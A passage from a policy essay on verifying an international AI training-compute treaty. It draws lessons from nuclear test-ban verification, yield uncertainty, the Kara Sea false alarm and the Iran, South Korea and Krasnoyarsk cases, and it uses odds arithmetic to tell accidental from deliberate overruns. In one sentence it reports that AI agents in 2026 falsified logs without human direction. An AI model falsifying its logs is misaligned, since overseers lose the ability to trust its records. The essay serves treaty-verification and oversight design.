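| 1 | 12% | 27% |
| 6 | 49% | 82% |

Inspectors would probably do better than this by choosing the most suspicious events, though they might also miss evidence underground. The pattern fits the view of Foster's staff that the Soviet Union could probably get away with one small test, or a few, but not a meaningful series. According to McCone's notes, one new weapon, a fusion bomb, would need six or eight tests to reach even limited effectiveness. An AI developer might need only one successful run, so monitors could not rely on repeated breaches to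 give them more chances, although a long run does provide new evidence every day.

Washington had already reduced its demand from 12–20 inspections to eight to ten, a cut that Kennedy called substantial in a letter of December 1962 (*Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, 1963). Khrushchev had understood that the Americans might accept two to four. The cut also hurt US credibility. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet diplomat Fedorenko argues that the earlier quota must have had no foundation, since Washington had halved it.

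The US estimate of the false alarm rate had been wrong. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963), Romania's delegate quotes American statements that US scientists, using records from 1932–36, had made an arithmetical error and overestimated the number of earthquakes. The American delegate had replied that his government used the best data it had at the time. An AI treaty that fixed its inspection quota in the first year could have the same problem, because nobody would yet know how often compliant data centres triggered alarms.

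The number of visits also meant little until the parties agreed what a visit was, since seven narrow inspections might have revealed less than three thorough ones. At the same meeting, the United States attached conditions to its offer of seven. The country requesting an inspection would choose the event, after submitting data from at least four seismic stations. Its inspectors could search an area of up to 500 square kilometres, and about 14 of the team's 20–28 members would be technical experts from the requesting side. The host could exclude a sensitive defence installation, but the other side could then cancel the visit without losing it from its quota. Moscow had not replied to these proposals.

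### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismographs could easily detect explosions of that size, but it was hard to measure them accurately enough to tell 140 kilotons from 160. A cap on training compute would raise a similar problem.

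The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, gives the usual uncertainty in American estimates of Soviet test yields as a factor of two. A test at exactly the 150-kiloton limit would therefore produce an estimate between 75 and 300 kilotons about 95% of the time. About half of the estimates for such tests would be above the limit, even though the tests were lawful.

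Depending on the method, about ten of the more than 200 Soviet nuclear tests since 1974 had best yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about the same number appeared to exceed the limit. All the estimates were within the range expected if both countries had complied.

A government could not safely rely on this uncertainty to test above the limit, because it could not predict whether a reading would be too high or too low. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a 200-kiloton test would have about a one in five chance of appearing lawful, but also a 13% chance of measuring above 300 kilotons. Over ten such tests, the chance of at least one reading above 300 would be about 74%. But ten lawful tests at exactly 150 kilotons would also have a 22% chance of producing at least one reading that high, so even a very high reading would not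 prove a violation.

Analysts can reduce random error by combining independent methods. If each method has an uncertainty factor of K, then n of them together have a factor of K^(1/√n). Two methods that each have a factor of two give a combined factor of 1.6, and three give 1.5. Combining methods does not reduce an error that affects every measurement in the same direction.

American estimates of Soviet yields had such an error. The Americans had based their formula for estimating yield from shaking mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The colder rock under the main Soviet site transmitted it better, so Soviet tests looked larger than they were. The same formula put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 at 300 kilotons.

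van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe how the US government handled the correction. In 1977 a scientific panel advising the Air Force monitors agreed that one was needed, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, so that analysts would be unlikely to underestimate a Soviet test. That made them less likely to miss a breach and more likely to see one where there was none. From 1981 to 1990 the government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the failure to account properly for geology for what they called incorrect claims of cheating.

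Van der Vink and Paine believe that officials opposed to a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. Paine worked for an organisation that campaigned on nuclear weapons, and both men clearly favour a ban, but the measurements support their complaint about the accusations. In 1988, Soviet scientists visited Nevada to watch an American test being measured with Washington's preferred on-site method, which gave a yield of 155–163 kilotons. The State Department said the test was within the limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismographs had measured it at 140 kilotons.

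### The understanding on slight breaches

The two governments had expected some honest mistakes, because weapon designers cannot predict a test's yield exactly. In October 1974 the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Stoessel, obtained an oral understanding about such mistakes. According to the text on the Federation of American Scientists' website, one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation, but they would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations.

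Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, learned of the understanding more than a year later. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* (1976), he called it "too loose", warned that it could make compliance seriously difficult to monitor, and asked for much tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment.

The White House mostly kept the understanding as it was. *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* instructed Stoessel not to agree to any particular size for a permissible breach. The United States would check that each slight breach was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit. Leaving the size undefined denied Moscow a higher limit to aim for, but it also left the parties with no agreed way to tell a slight breach from a serious one.

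Scowcroft's memorandum also permitted American tests with a design yield of up to 150 kilotons. If designers aim exactly at a limit and are as likely to overshoot as undershoot, they will exceed it about half the time without intending to cheat. The memorandum called for measures to make this less likely. The simplest measure would have been to design for a lower yield.

### The Kara Sea event

Fast monitoring can also lead to a false accusation even when the technical data are good. On 16 August 1997, seismographs recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia had its nuclear test site. The year before, Russia had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions.

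About an hour later, an international data centre in Virginia automatically located the event under the Kara Sea, well away from the test site. Even so, the CIA issued an alert on 18 August that Russia had probably tested a nuclear weapon. Smith (1997), in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, reports that government specialists had thought the event was probably at sea but might have been at the test site. The alert left out this doubt and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test. The US government complained privately to Russia and on 27 August released a statement that the event had "explosive characteristics".

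The analysts had reasons to be suspicious. Satellites had photographed equipment going into the ground at the test site, and one analyst thought the activity that week looked just like preparations for earlier tests. Earthquakes there were also rare, and Ringdal (1997) mentions only one confirmed earlier case near Novaya Zemlya, from 1986. But activity on land was evidence of an explosion under the sea only if something connected the two. An aircraft that flew downwind of the site on 14 August had found no radioactive trace of an explosion, though that was two days before the event.

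Richards and Kim (1997), seismologists at Columbia University, argued that the location alone ruled out a test. The sea was about 400 metres deep there, and a test would have needed a huge drilling operation that nobody had seen. The nearest station in the treaty network, in northern Norway, was out of action that day, so researchers looked for data from other stations, and one in Finland had recorded a pattern of waves typical of an earthquake. A smaller tremor followed nearby four hours later, as often happens after earthquakes.

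The CIA took much longer to withdraw its suspicion than to raise it. Its specialists concluded in early September that the event had occurred at sea and had no connection with the test site, but the agency did not publicly rule out a nuclear explosion until 4 November, 80 days after the event. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) notes that the expert panel behind that announcement still would not say whether the event was an earthquake or some other explosion. Most seismologists who had studied it thought it was an earthquake.

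An AI treaty body could avoid some of these mistakes by stating the uncertainty in each alert and requiring a correction as soon as the evidence changes. Richards and Kim observe that governments may need to decide quickly, days or weeks before the best data arrive. An early alert can still be useful if it prompts a check and nobody treats it as a verdict.

### Whether an AI treaty should forgive slight breaches

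An AI treaty would need some tolerance, because operators and monitors will sometimes count the same run differently. Without it, a 3% accounting difference on a run close to the cap would become a diplomatic dispute.

But the nuclear understanding is a poor model for limits on the size of a training run. A weapon designer learns the yield only after the explosion, whereas an operator can count operations during training and have the software stop the run before it reaches the limit. Operators can also leave a margin for error. If their count is typically off by 5% of the cap and they plan every run to end at 90% of it, they will exceed the cap only about once in 44 runs.

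A government could exploit an allowance of two slight breaches a year by using it every year. As a test, it could order the small overrun described earlier and call it a mistake. If "slight" had no definition, the government could make each overrun a little larger than the last. If the allowance applied to each laboratory rather than each country, a government with ten laboratories could claim 20 breaches a year.

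The gain from tolerated overruns would depend mainly on how large they were allowed to be. Two overruns a year of 5% at the MIRI cap would add 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of one lawful run at that cap. Two of 50% would add as much as another full run. The tolerance also has to be a percentage of the limit that applies, rather than a fixed amount. The MIRI draft caps post-training of older models at 10²³ FLOP, so an extra 10²³ there would double the permitted amount.

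The parties could keep the 1974 duty to consult, limit tolerated overruns to perhaps 5%, and set a deadline for operators to report their own overruns. They could also deduct twice the excess from the computation allowed for the country's next large run. A government would then lose more computation than it gained even if the overrun was deliberate, so nobody would have to prove intent for a small one. The tolerance should not cover unreported runs or hidden clusters, because a measurement error does not explain why an operator failed to declare them.

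## Signs that separate an accident from a deliberate breach

Once checks have confirmed a breach too large to tolerate, the other parties will want to know why it happened. Nobody can observe a government's intent directly, so investigators have to infer it from what officials, managers and engineers did before, during and after the breach.

A sign is useful if it is much more common with one kind of breach than with the other. Investigators can combine signs in the same way that monitors combine weak meter readings:

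new odds of an accident = old odds × (chance of the sign if accidental ÷ chance of the sign if deliberate)

If nine in ten breaches of a treaty are accidental, the odds that a given breach was an accident start at 9 to 1. If 60% of accidental violators report their own breach and only 5% of deliberate ones do, a self-report is 12 times as likely after an accident as after a deliberate breach. A self-report therefore raises the odds of an accident to 108 to 1, or about 99%. If the government stays silent, the odds fall to about 3.8 to 1, because 40% of accidental violators and 95% of deliberate ones don't report.

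These numbers are illustrative, since there is no history of AI treaty breaches to estimate them from. The starting odds matter as much as the sign. If they were 1 to 1, as they might be under a treaty as demanding as the MIRI draft, the same self-report would raise them to only 12 to 1.

### When violators imitate accidents

Governments will learn which signs others trust. If self-reports bring lenient treatment, some deliberate violators will report their breaches and call them mistakes. The table shows the effect of more deliberate violators doing this while the share of accidental violators who report stays at 60%.

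| Deliberate violators who self-report | Odds of an accident after a self-report | Odds after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 108 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 20% | 27 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 40% | 13.5 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 60% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

At 40%, a self-report raises the chance of an accident only from 90% to 93%. At 60%, it is no evidence either way. The parties may still want to encourage self-reports because they shorten detection time, but should stop treating them as a sign of innocence.

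A deliberate violator will imitate an accident if it expects to lose less that way than by staying silent. In the earlier example, a government has a 30% chance of being caught and loses 4 if it is, so its expected loss from silence is 1.2. If it would lose only 0.5 by reporting a "mistake" and could keep the model it trained, it does better to confess falsely. If it also has to delete the model, which is worth 1 to it, it loses 1.5 by confessing and does better to stay silent. A government that really made a mistake loses much less by deleting the model, because it never planned to have the extra training.

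Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal. Timing also matters, because a government that reports a breach before anyone has asked about it gives up a real chance of never being caught, while one that reports after inspectors have booked a visit gives up very little.

Some signs are hard to fake because they depend on records from before the breach. A government cannot easily invent a two-year history of honest counting errors if another party has held copies of the logs all along.

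### Eight signs and the records they need

The chances in this table are rough judgements for illustration. The self-report figures assume that violators have already learned to imitate accidents.

| Sign | Chance if accidental | Chance if deliberate | Effect on odds of an accident | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large excess that produces a more useful model | 5% | 50% | ÷10 | Approved plan, count of operations, tests of the model |
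| Same breach again after a warning | 10% | 50% | ÷5 | Earlier overruns, warnings and replies |
| Errors that always favour the operator | 10% | 60% | ÷6 | Declared and measured totals for every run |
| Preparation | 4% | 60% | ÷15 | Changes to software limits, orders, chip purchases |
| Concealment | 10% | 80% | ÷8 | Tamper-evident logs with copies held elsewhere |
| Prompt self-report | 60% | 40% | ×1.5 | Times of the first internal alert and of the report |
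| Full access for investigators | 80% | 40% | ×2 | Requests, refusals and delays |
| Correction that gives up the gain | 80% | 20% | ×4 | Location of every copy of the weights, proof of deletion |

Investigators should compare the size of an excess with what the operator planned. If counts are typically off by 5% of the limit, a run planned to end exactly at the limit will finish at least 8% over it about once in 18 times. If the plan was to stop at 90% of the limit, ordinary error would produce such an excess only about once in 6,000 runs, so investigators should look for a specific fault or a decision to exceed the limit. An excess of the same size may have improved the model if it came at the end of a successful run, but not if the extra operations were lost in a crash.

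Repeated overruns can be accidental even when they are unlikely to be bad luck. The careful operator described earlier, which exceeds the limit about once in 44 runs, would have only about a 1% chance of three overruns in 20 runs by bad luck, but one faulty counter could cause all three. The best evidence is what happened after the first warning, because from then on the operator knew about the problem.

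Honest errors should sometimes help the operator and sometimes hurt it. If both are equally likely, the chance that six in a row all help is 1 in 64. But an innocent error in the method can also push every result the same way, as happened with American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests. Investigators also need figures for lawful runs, because if they examine only runs that exceeded the limit, every error they find will be an undercount.

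Preparation is the strongest sign of a deliberate breach in the table, because accidents aren't planned. But an engineer who raises an automatic limit during maintenance and forgets to restore it can appear to have been preparing a breach, so investigators need to know who ordered the change and what reason they gave at the time.

Concealment shows that somebody knew about a problem, but not necessarily that the government did. An engineer may hide an honest mistake to keep her job, and a company may withhold data to protect trade secrets. In 2026, AI agents reportedly falsified logs without any person deciding to cheat. Concealment is much stronger evidence of a deliberate breach if it began before the breach than if it began afterwards.

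Cooperation after exposure is weaker evidence of an accident than it seems. Libya admitted in 2003 that it had worked for years on an undeclared nuclear weapons programme. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) quotes the IAEA's later finding that Libya had since given inspectors "unrestricted and prompt access". Libya's policy had changed, but the original breach was still deliberate.

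Investigators must also avoid counting one decision as several pieces of evidence. A government that decides to cooperate will probably report the breach, admit inspectors and correct the problem. Multiplying the effects of those three actions would raise the odds of an accident 12-fold, but all three may follow from a single instruction by a minister who hopes to look innocent.

### How nuclear officials judge intent

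Nuclear inspectors have used similar signs for decades. In *Defining Noncompliance*, Carlson, who then headed Australia's nuclear safeguards office, suggests how to decide whether a state's failure to declare nuclear material or activities was inadvertent. He would look for deliberate falsehoods and attempts at concealment, and consider whether the material or activity could contribute to a weapon.

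Carlson compares seven states that seriously broke their safeguards agreements. The IAEA's board found Romania, Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran in non-compliance, but not South Korea or Egypt. Undeclared production of material usable in weapons did not distinguish the two groups, because all seven states had either done it or, in Egypt's case, run small experiments related to it. Plans to scale up production did distinguish them, because Carlson lists such plans for all five states found in non-compliance and for neither of the others. Iraq, North Korea and Iran obstructed inspectors, but Romania and Libya did not, so an absence of obstruction did not mean that a breach was harmless.

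The board had weighed these same factors, so the comparison shows how it made its decisions but not whether they were right. A finding of non-compliance is also a judgement about how serious a breach is, and only partly about intent.

Carlson argues that governments should judge on the balance of probabilities, since an agency that waited for proof would fail to give timely warning. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the agency only has to show that a significant activity was undeclared and that its purpose was not clearly peaceful. The state must then cooperate fully to show that the activity had no military purpose. An AI treaty could shift the burden of proof in the same way when a run is missing from the declarations and its operator cannot produce the logs.

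The dates of three older cases show how far apart a breach, its detection and a judgement about it can be.

| Case | Breach | Detection | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's first heavy-water excess | By 17 February 2016 | 17 February 2016 | A US official said that month that Iran had hidden nothing |
| Iran's second heavy-water excess | By 8 November 2016 | 8 November 2016 | Critics called it knowing a week later |
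| Iran's uranium stockpile | By 1 July 2019 | 1 July 2019 | No inference needed: Iran had announced it on 8 May |
| South Korea's experiments | 1979–2000 | First trace in November 1997, wider disclosure in August 2004 | IAEA board, 26 November 2004 |
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | From about 1979 | July 1983 | US findings in 1984 and 1985, Soviet admission in October 1989 |

### Iran: similar excesses, different intent

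The final nuclear deal with Iran, which took effect in January 2016, limited Iran's stock of heavy water to 130 tonnes. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and some reactors that can make plutonium need it to operate.

On 17 February 2016 the IAEA measured Iran's heavy water at 130.9 tonnes, 0.7% over the limit. According to SBS, Iran had shipped 20 tonnes abroad by the following Wednesday. A US official quoted by Rudaw said that Iran "made no effort to hide anything". *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran’s Heavy Water* (2016), from the Washington think tank FDD, objected that the IAEA had reported the correction before verifying how much Iran had shipped.

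Most of the signs suggested an accident. The excess was small, inspectors could see it, and Iran corrected it quickly. The excess also had little military use, because Iran had removed and disabled the core vessel of its unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak.

The second excess was smaller but more suspicious. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) gives the sequence. Inspectors measured 130.0 tonnes on 25 October. On 2 November the agency's director general raised his concern with Ali Akbar Salehi, an Iranian vice-president and head of the country's atomic energy organisation. On 8 November the stock was 130.1 tonnes. The next day Iran announced plans to export five tonnes, and it later added six more. All 11 tonnes left Iran on 19 November, and the IAEA verified them at their destination on 6 December.

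*Analysis of the IAEA's Fourth Iran Deal Report* (Albright and Stricker, 2016) argues that Iran knowingly exceeded the cap on heavy water, because it kept producing for two weeks after reaching the cap when it could have poured the excess into a river. Officials close to the IAEA also told Albright and Stricker that Iran was increasingly claiming not to understand the rules, as it had in earlier disputes.

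Their production figures also suggest that Iran was not trying to build up a stockpile. The plant had averaged about 0.05 tonnes a day since the end of August. At that rate the stock would have grown by 0.7 tonnes in the two weeks after it reached the cap, but it rose by only about 0.1 tonnes, so production had probably slowed sharply.

The second excess was probably deliberate under the definitions used here, since a senior official knew about the problem and could have stopped it. An investigator who looked only at its size, its visibility and the quick correction, and not at the record of the warning, would have called it an accident. An innocent explanation is still possible. *Iran has exceeded the limits of its nuclear deal again* (Forster, 2016) describes the cap as one of the deal's "soft limits", and a government that sincerely believed this might have thought a brief excess was allowed.

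Iran stated its intent publicly in 2019, so nobody had to infer it. The United States had left the nuclear deal the year before and reimposed sanctions. On 8 May, Iran's Supreme National Security Council said that Iran would no longer observe the limits on its stocks of heavy water and enriched uranium, and gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore the economic benefits it expected (Iran Watch, *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties*, 2019).

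The excesses that followed were about as small as those of 2016. On 1 July the IAEA (2019) found 205.0 kg of enriched uranium, against a limit of 202.8 kg. In November the stock of heavy water reached 131.5 tonnes, 1.2% over the cap, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran breaches another nuclear deal cap* (2019).

Iran also reported some of these excesses itself. It told the agency about the heavy water the day before inspectors measured it. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) records that when Iran began enriching uranium beyond the permitted 3.67%, it first gave the agency new design information and then its own estimate of the enrichment level, 4.5%. The small size of the excesses and the self-reporting would have suggested an accident, but they were weak evidence once the government had publicly announced its plans.

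It remained disputed whether these were breaches, because Iran claimed that paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal entitled it to stop complying after the United States brought back sanctions. NIAC, an Iranian American advocacy group, adds that the United States had just revoked the waivers that let foreign buyers take Iran's excess material, which made the limits harder to meet. Iran could still have produced less. An investigator can establish that a government gave an order without settling whether the order was lawful.

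### South Korea: who knew?

South Korea's undeclared experiments were very small. In 2000, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute used lasers to enrich 0.2 grams of uranium to an average of about 10%, with some of it reaching 77%. In 1982, researchers tried to separate plutonium from irradiated uranium that contained about 0.7 grams of it, less than a ten-thousandth of the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) also describes a failed enrichment experiment from 1979–81 and other unreported uranium work.

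But the pattern lasted for about two decades and included false records. In May 1982 South Korea listed a small fuel assembly as still inside a research reactor, although scientists had removed it and were dissolving it that spring. The next year South Korea reported the assembly as discarded and unirradiated, even though it had been irradiated for 82 days.

In November 1997, the IAEA found two particles with plutonium in samples from the site. The technique was new and the agency treated the result cautiously. It raised the matter in December 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation until March 2004, after more samples had confirmed the finding. South Korea also refused two requests to visit its laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003. It admitted inspectors in March 2004 but would not let them take samples, and it still maintained that the laser work used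 no nuclear material.

South Korea reported the laser experiments itself, but late, on 23 August 2004. A new agreement with the IAEA had come into force that February, requiring a broader declaration and giving inspectors more access. The disclosure was also incomplete. Inspectors uncovered some of the uranium processing themselves, and South Korea described the 1979–81 experiment only after the agency used public information to ask about it.

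After August, South Korea cooperated actively. It gave inspectors access to scientists, sites and samples, and the agency sealed the main equipment. Some questions remained open because the institute had dismantled several laboratories years earlier and, according to officials, no operating records of the plutonium experiment survived.

Officials said the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge. The institute's president had authorised the laser experiments, which involved about 14 scientists. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the institute did not tell its ministry until late June 2004 and seems to have thought it could hide such a small amount of uranium. If so, the breach was deliberate for the institute's management but accidental for the government. The refusals of 2002–03 don't settle whether the government knew, since officials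 could have been protecting a secret or repeating false assurances from the institute.

According to the chair's conclusion (IAEA, 2004), on 26 November 2004 the IAEA's board expressed serious concern about South Korea's case, but noted that the quantities were small, welcomed the country's cooperation and made no finding of non-compliance. Goldschmidt, who had run the agency's safeguards department, thinks the board made a mistake, at least partly for political reasons. He would treat failures that lasted a long time or involved deliberate concealment as non-compliance. Carlson rejects this approach as rigid and wants the board to weigh each case. By 2022 the IAEA had reported six states to the Security Council for non-compliance, not including South Korea, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna.

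An AI treaty body would have the same trouble if a state laboratory had run small forbidden experiments for years. Counting FLOP would show that the experiments were minor, but to find out whether ministers knew, investigators would need the laboratory's authorisations, its reports to the ministry, and a record of who answered inspectors' earlier questions.

### Krasnoyarsk: a deliberate breach with an ordinary motive

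The ABM Treaty restricted where early-warning radars could stand and required them to face outwards, so that neither side could use them to direct a nationwide missile defence. The radar near Krasnoyarsk pointed across Soviet territory. An American satellite first photographed it in July 1983, after several years of construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*.

Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty allowed such radars anywhere. The Reagan administration told Congress in January 1984 that the radar "almost certainly constitutes a violation" (Reagan Library, 1984). By February 1985 it had dropped the words "almost certainly" (Reagan Library, 1985). Washington therefore took about a year and a half after detection to reach a firm public conclusion, even though the radar was a ten-storey building that could not be moved.

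Soviet officials privately agreed. In a note dated 24 December 1986, since published by the National Security Archive, Vitaly Katayev, an arms expert on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inwards. Moscow kept denying a violation. In September 1987 it let American politicians, scientists and journalists visit the site, where they took over 1,000 photographs without interference. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States committed to the treaty for another nine or ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reports that the official making the offer still rejected the charge of a violation. Granting access and offering to fix a breach therefore don't show that the breach was accidental or that the state's explanation is true.

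Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze finally admitted the violation publicly on 23 October 1989. He suggested that the military had misled civilian leaders, and said it "took some time" for them to learn the whole truth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, doubts this because two years earlier Shevardnadze had signed a document about using the radar as a bargaining chip. The breach would be deliberate even if his account of what he knew was true, since the defence minister had backed the site.

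The American inference about motive was less accurate. Washington worried that the Soviet Union was preparing a nationwide missile defence, and the radar seemed to fit that plan. But two former Soviet experts, quoted by Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), say the Soviets chose the site because of cost, since a permitted site in the far north would have had brutal weather and no infrastructure. The CIA had reached much the same conclusion in an internal report of June 1986, but the public could not read it until 2000.

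Under an AI treaty, a ministry might put a large cluster in an unmonitored building because the approved site lacked electricity. If the ministry knew this was forbidden, the breach would be deliberate, and it would probably lie about it. Other governments would still be wrong to conclude that the ministry was racing to build superintelligence. To judge its purpose, they would need evidence of both who chose the building and what the chips computed.

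### A training run that ends 8% over the limit

A hypothetical laboratory has 10,000 chips and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Its approved plan is to stop the run at 9 × 10²³ FLOP, but the run ends at 1.08 × 10²⁴. At the speed calculated earlier, the part above the limit takes a little over two hours. The government reports the breach the next morning, before anybody asks.

In one version, a power failure interrupts the run. The software restarts from a saved checkpoint but loses 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP from its count, so when the automatic stop triggers at the planned figure, the true total is 8% over the limit. The logs are complete and show the fault. The laboratory deletes every checkpoint saved after the run passed the limit while inspectors watch.

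In the other version, a ministry official orders the laboratory to raise the automatic stop to 1.08 × 10²⁴ two days before the run. Somebody later deletes the order from the laboratory's log, but the treaty body holds a copy. Before the government reports the breach, the laboratory sends the finished weights to a military site that inspectors cannot enter.

The table uses the illustrative chances given earlier and also counts the absence of a sign as evidence. For example, 96% of accidental breaches and 40% of deliberate ones show no preparation, so finding none multiplies the odds of an accident by 2.4.

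| Evidence | Odds of an accident after the power failure | Odds of an accident after the ministry's order |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Self-report | 13.5 to 1 | 13.5 to 1 |
| Preparation | None: 32 to 1 | Raised stop: 0.9 to 1 |
| Concealment | None: 146 to 1 | Deleted order: 0.11 to 1 |
| Correction | Checkpoints deleted: 583 to 1 | Weights kept: 0.028 to 1 |

In the first version, the breach was almost certainly an accident. In the second, the odds are about 36 to 1 that it was deliberate, even though the size of the excess and the self-report are the same.

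Both results depend on the pieces of evidence being independent. If an emergency move to another site explained the raised stop, the missing log entry and the transfer of the weights, investigators should not count all three in full. If they counted only the raised stop, the odds would be close to even. In the first version, a careful government could have staged the power failure and left clean logs. If investigators counted only the self-report and the deletion, the odds of an accident would be 54 to 1.

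The result would also change if a manager at a private laboratory had raised the stop without telling the ministry, because the order would no longer be evidence against the government. Investigators would then need to know whether the ministry received an alert in the last two hours of the run, who read it, and whether that person could have stopped the run.

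## Responding before intent is known

The other parties can stop a breach without knowing why it happened. A treaty can therefore require an interim halt, which implies no blame, as soon as there is credible evidence of a breach. Punishment, which should depend on intent, can wait until investigators have finished.

Training runs suit this approach because developers can resume from the latest saved checkpoint, so the main direct cost of a halt is idle hardware. If chips cost $30,000 each and last four years, leaving 10,000 of them idle costs about $205,000 a day, or $615,000 for three days. The harm needed to justify a halt can be calculated without estimating a government's intent. In the earlier example with 500 monitored sites, only about one automatic alarm in 366 was real, so halting every suspect run for three days would be worthwhile if a real breach would do more than about $225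 million of harm in that time. After experts re-ran part of the work, one alarm in five was real, which lowers the threshold to about $3 million.

If 180 false alarms a year each halted 10,000 chips for three days, the halts would cost about $110 million a year. The sequential test described earlier would limit false alarms to 40 a year and reduce the cost to about $25 million. The parties could repay honest operators from a common fund. They could also halt only the suspect job, because the same data centre may be running services for hospitals or banks.

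A government might also request a halt just to slow a rival down. The treaty could limit the number of requests and make the requesting government pay for the halt if its suspicion proves wrong.

Somebody also has to be able to enforce the halt. Scher and colleagues discuss two mechanisms that the United States and China could install to discourage withdrawal from their treaty: a mutual kill switch, which would let either country permanently shut off the other's large clusters, and the renewable chip licence described earlier. The licence is much better for an interim halt, because the parties can renew it if the suspicion turns out to be false.

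### Seven steps and their deadlines

Older treaties and courts offer a precedent for each step of a response. The table's last column gives illustrative deadlines for a monitored cluster of 10,000 chips, which could reach the MIRI draft's cap in 28 hours.

| Step | Precedent | Its deadline | Possible AI deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 1986 convention on nuclear accidents | "Forthwith" | One hour |
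| Interim halt | International Court of Justice, LaGrand case | Order one day after the request | Minutes |
| Preservation of records | Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 hours after inspectors reach the country | At the same moment as the halt |
| Clarification | Chemical Weapons Convention | 10 days | 24 hours |
| Inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention | Access within five days of notice | 12 hours |
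| Finding | Chemical Weapons Convention | Final report within 30 days of the inspection | 30 days |
| Remedy or penalty | 2015 Iran nuclear deal | About 65 days from complaint to sanctions | Remedy within days, penalty after the finding |

Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within months of the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Under the convention, a state must notify any country that an accident may affect and report the accident's time, place, nature and "assumed or established" cause. The state can therefore send a first message before it knows what went wrong. An AI treaty could use the same wording, so that a government would not have to delay its report until it could prove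 the breach was an accident.

The LaGrand case shows that a court can order a halt within a day, but that the order achieves little if nobody enforces it. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. American authorities had not told him of his right to contact his consulate. The court ordered a stay the next day, before deciding whether the United States had broken its treaty obligations, but Arizona executed him that same day. Two years later the court held that such orders are binding.

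Investigators need the records as they were when the halt began. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival at the border, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state under challenge to start logging every vehicle that leaves the suspect site. An AI operator could send the treaty body a copy of its logs and seal its checkpoints within minutes. It has to seal them before deleting anything, since deleting an unlawful model first would destroy evidence of how it came about.

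Asking for an explanation can settle a suspicion without an inspection, though it can take years. In 1973 American surveillance detected about 150 new silos at Soviet missile fields. The Soviet Union said they were launch control centres, which the 1972 limits allowed. According to a State Department report, the United States closed the matter in early 1977 because the silos were in use as control centres.

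Inspections can start sooner if they do not depend on a vote in favour. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival and must then let the team inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours. The Iran deal allowed up to 24 days when the IAEA asked to visit an undeclared site. The IAEA and Iran had 14 days to reach an agreement, a joint commission could then take seven days to decide by five votes out of eight, and Iran had three more days to comply. Inspectors can find traces of uranium long after 24 days, but a developer can copy a model's weights elsewhere and wipe the disks in an afternoon.

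The Iran deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions shows how to make a penalty hard to block. The test was how serious the breach was, so nobody had to prove why Iran had committed it. A party that complained of "significant non-performance" had to spend up to 35 days trying to settle the matter with the other parties. It could then notify the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the 30-day stage on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 28 September, though China and Russia rejected the move.

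The deal made its harshest measure automatic, but an AI treaty should probably make a milder one automatic instead. The halt could take effect unless the parties voted to lift it, while sanctions would need a vote in favour. An honest government halted by mistake would then lose a few days of computing.

### The launchers of 1976

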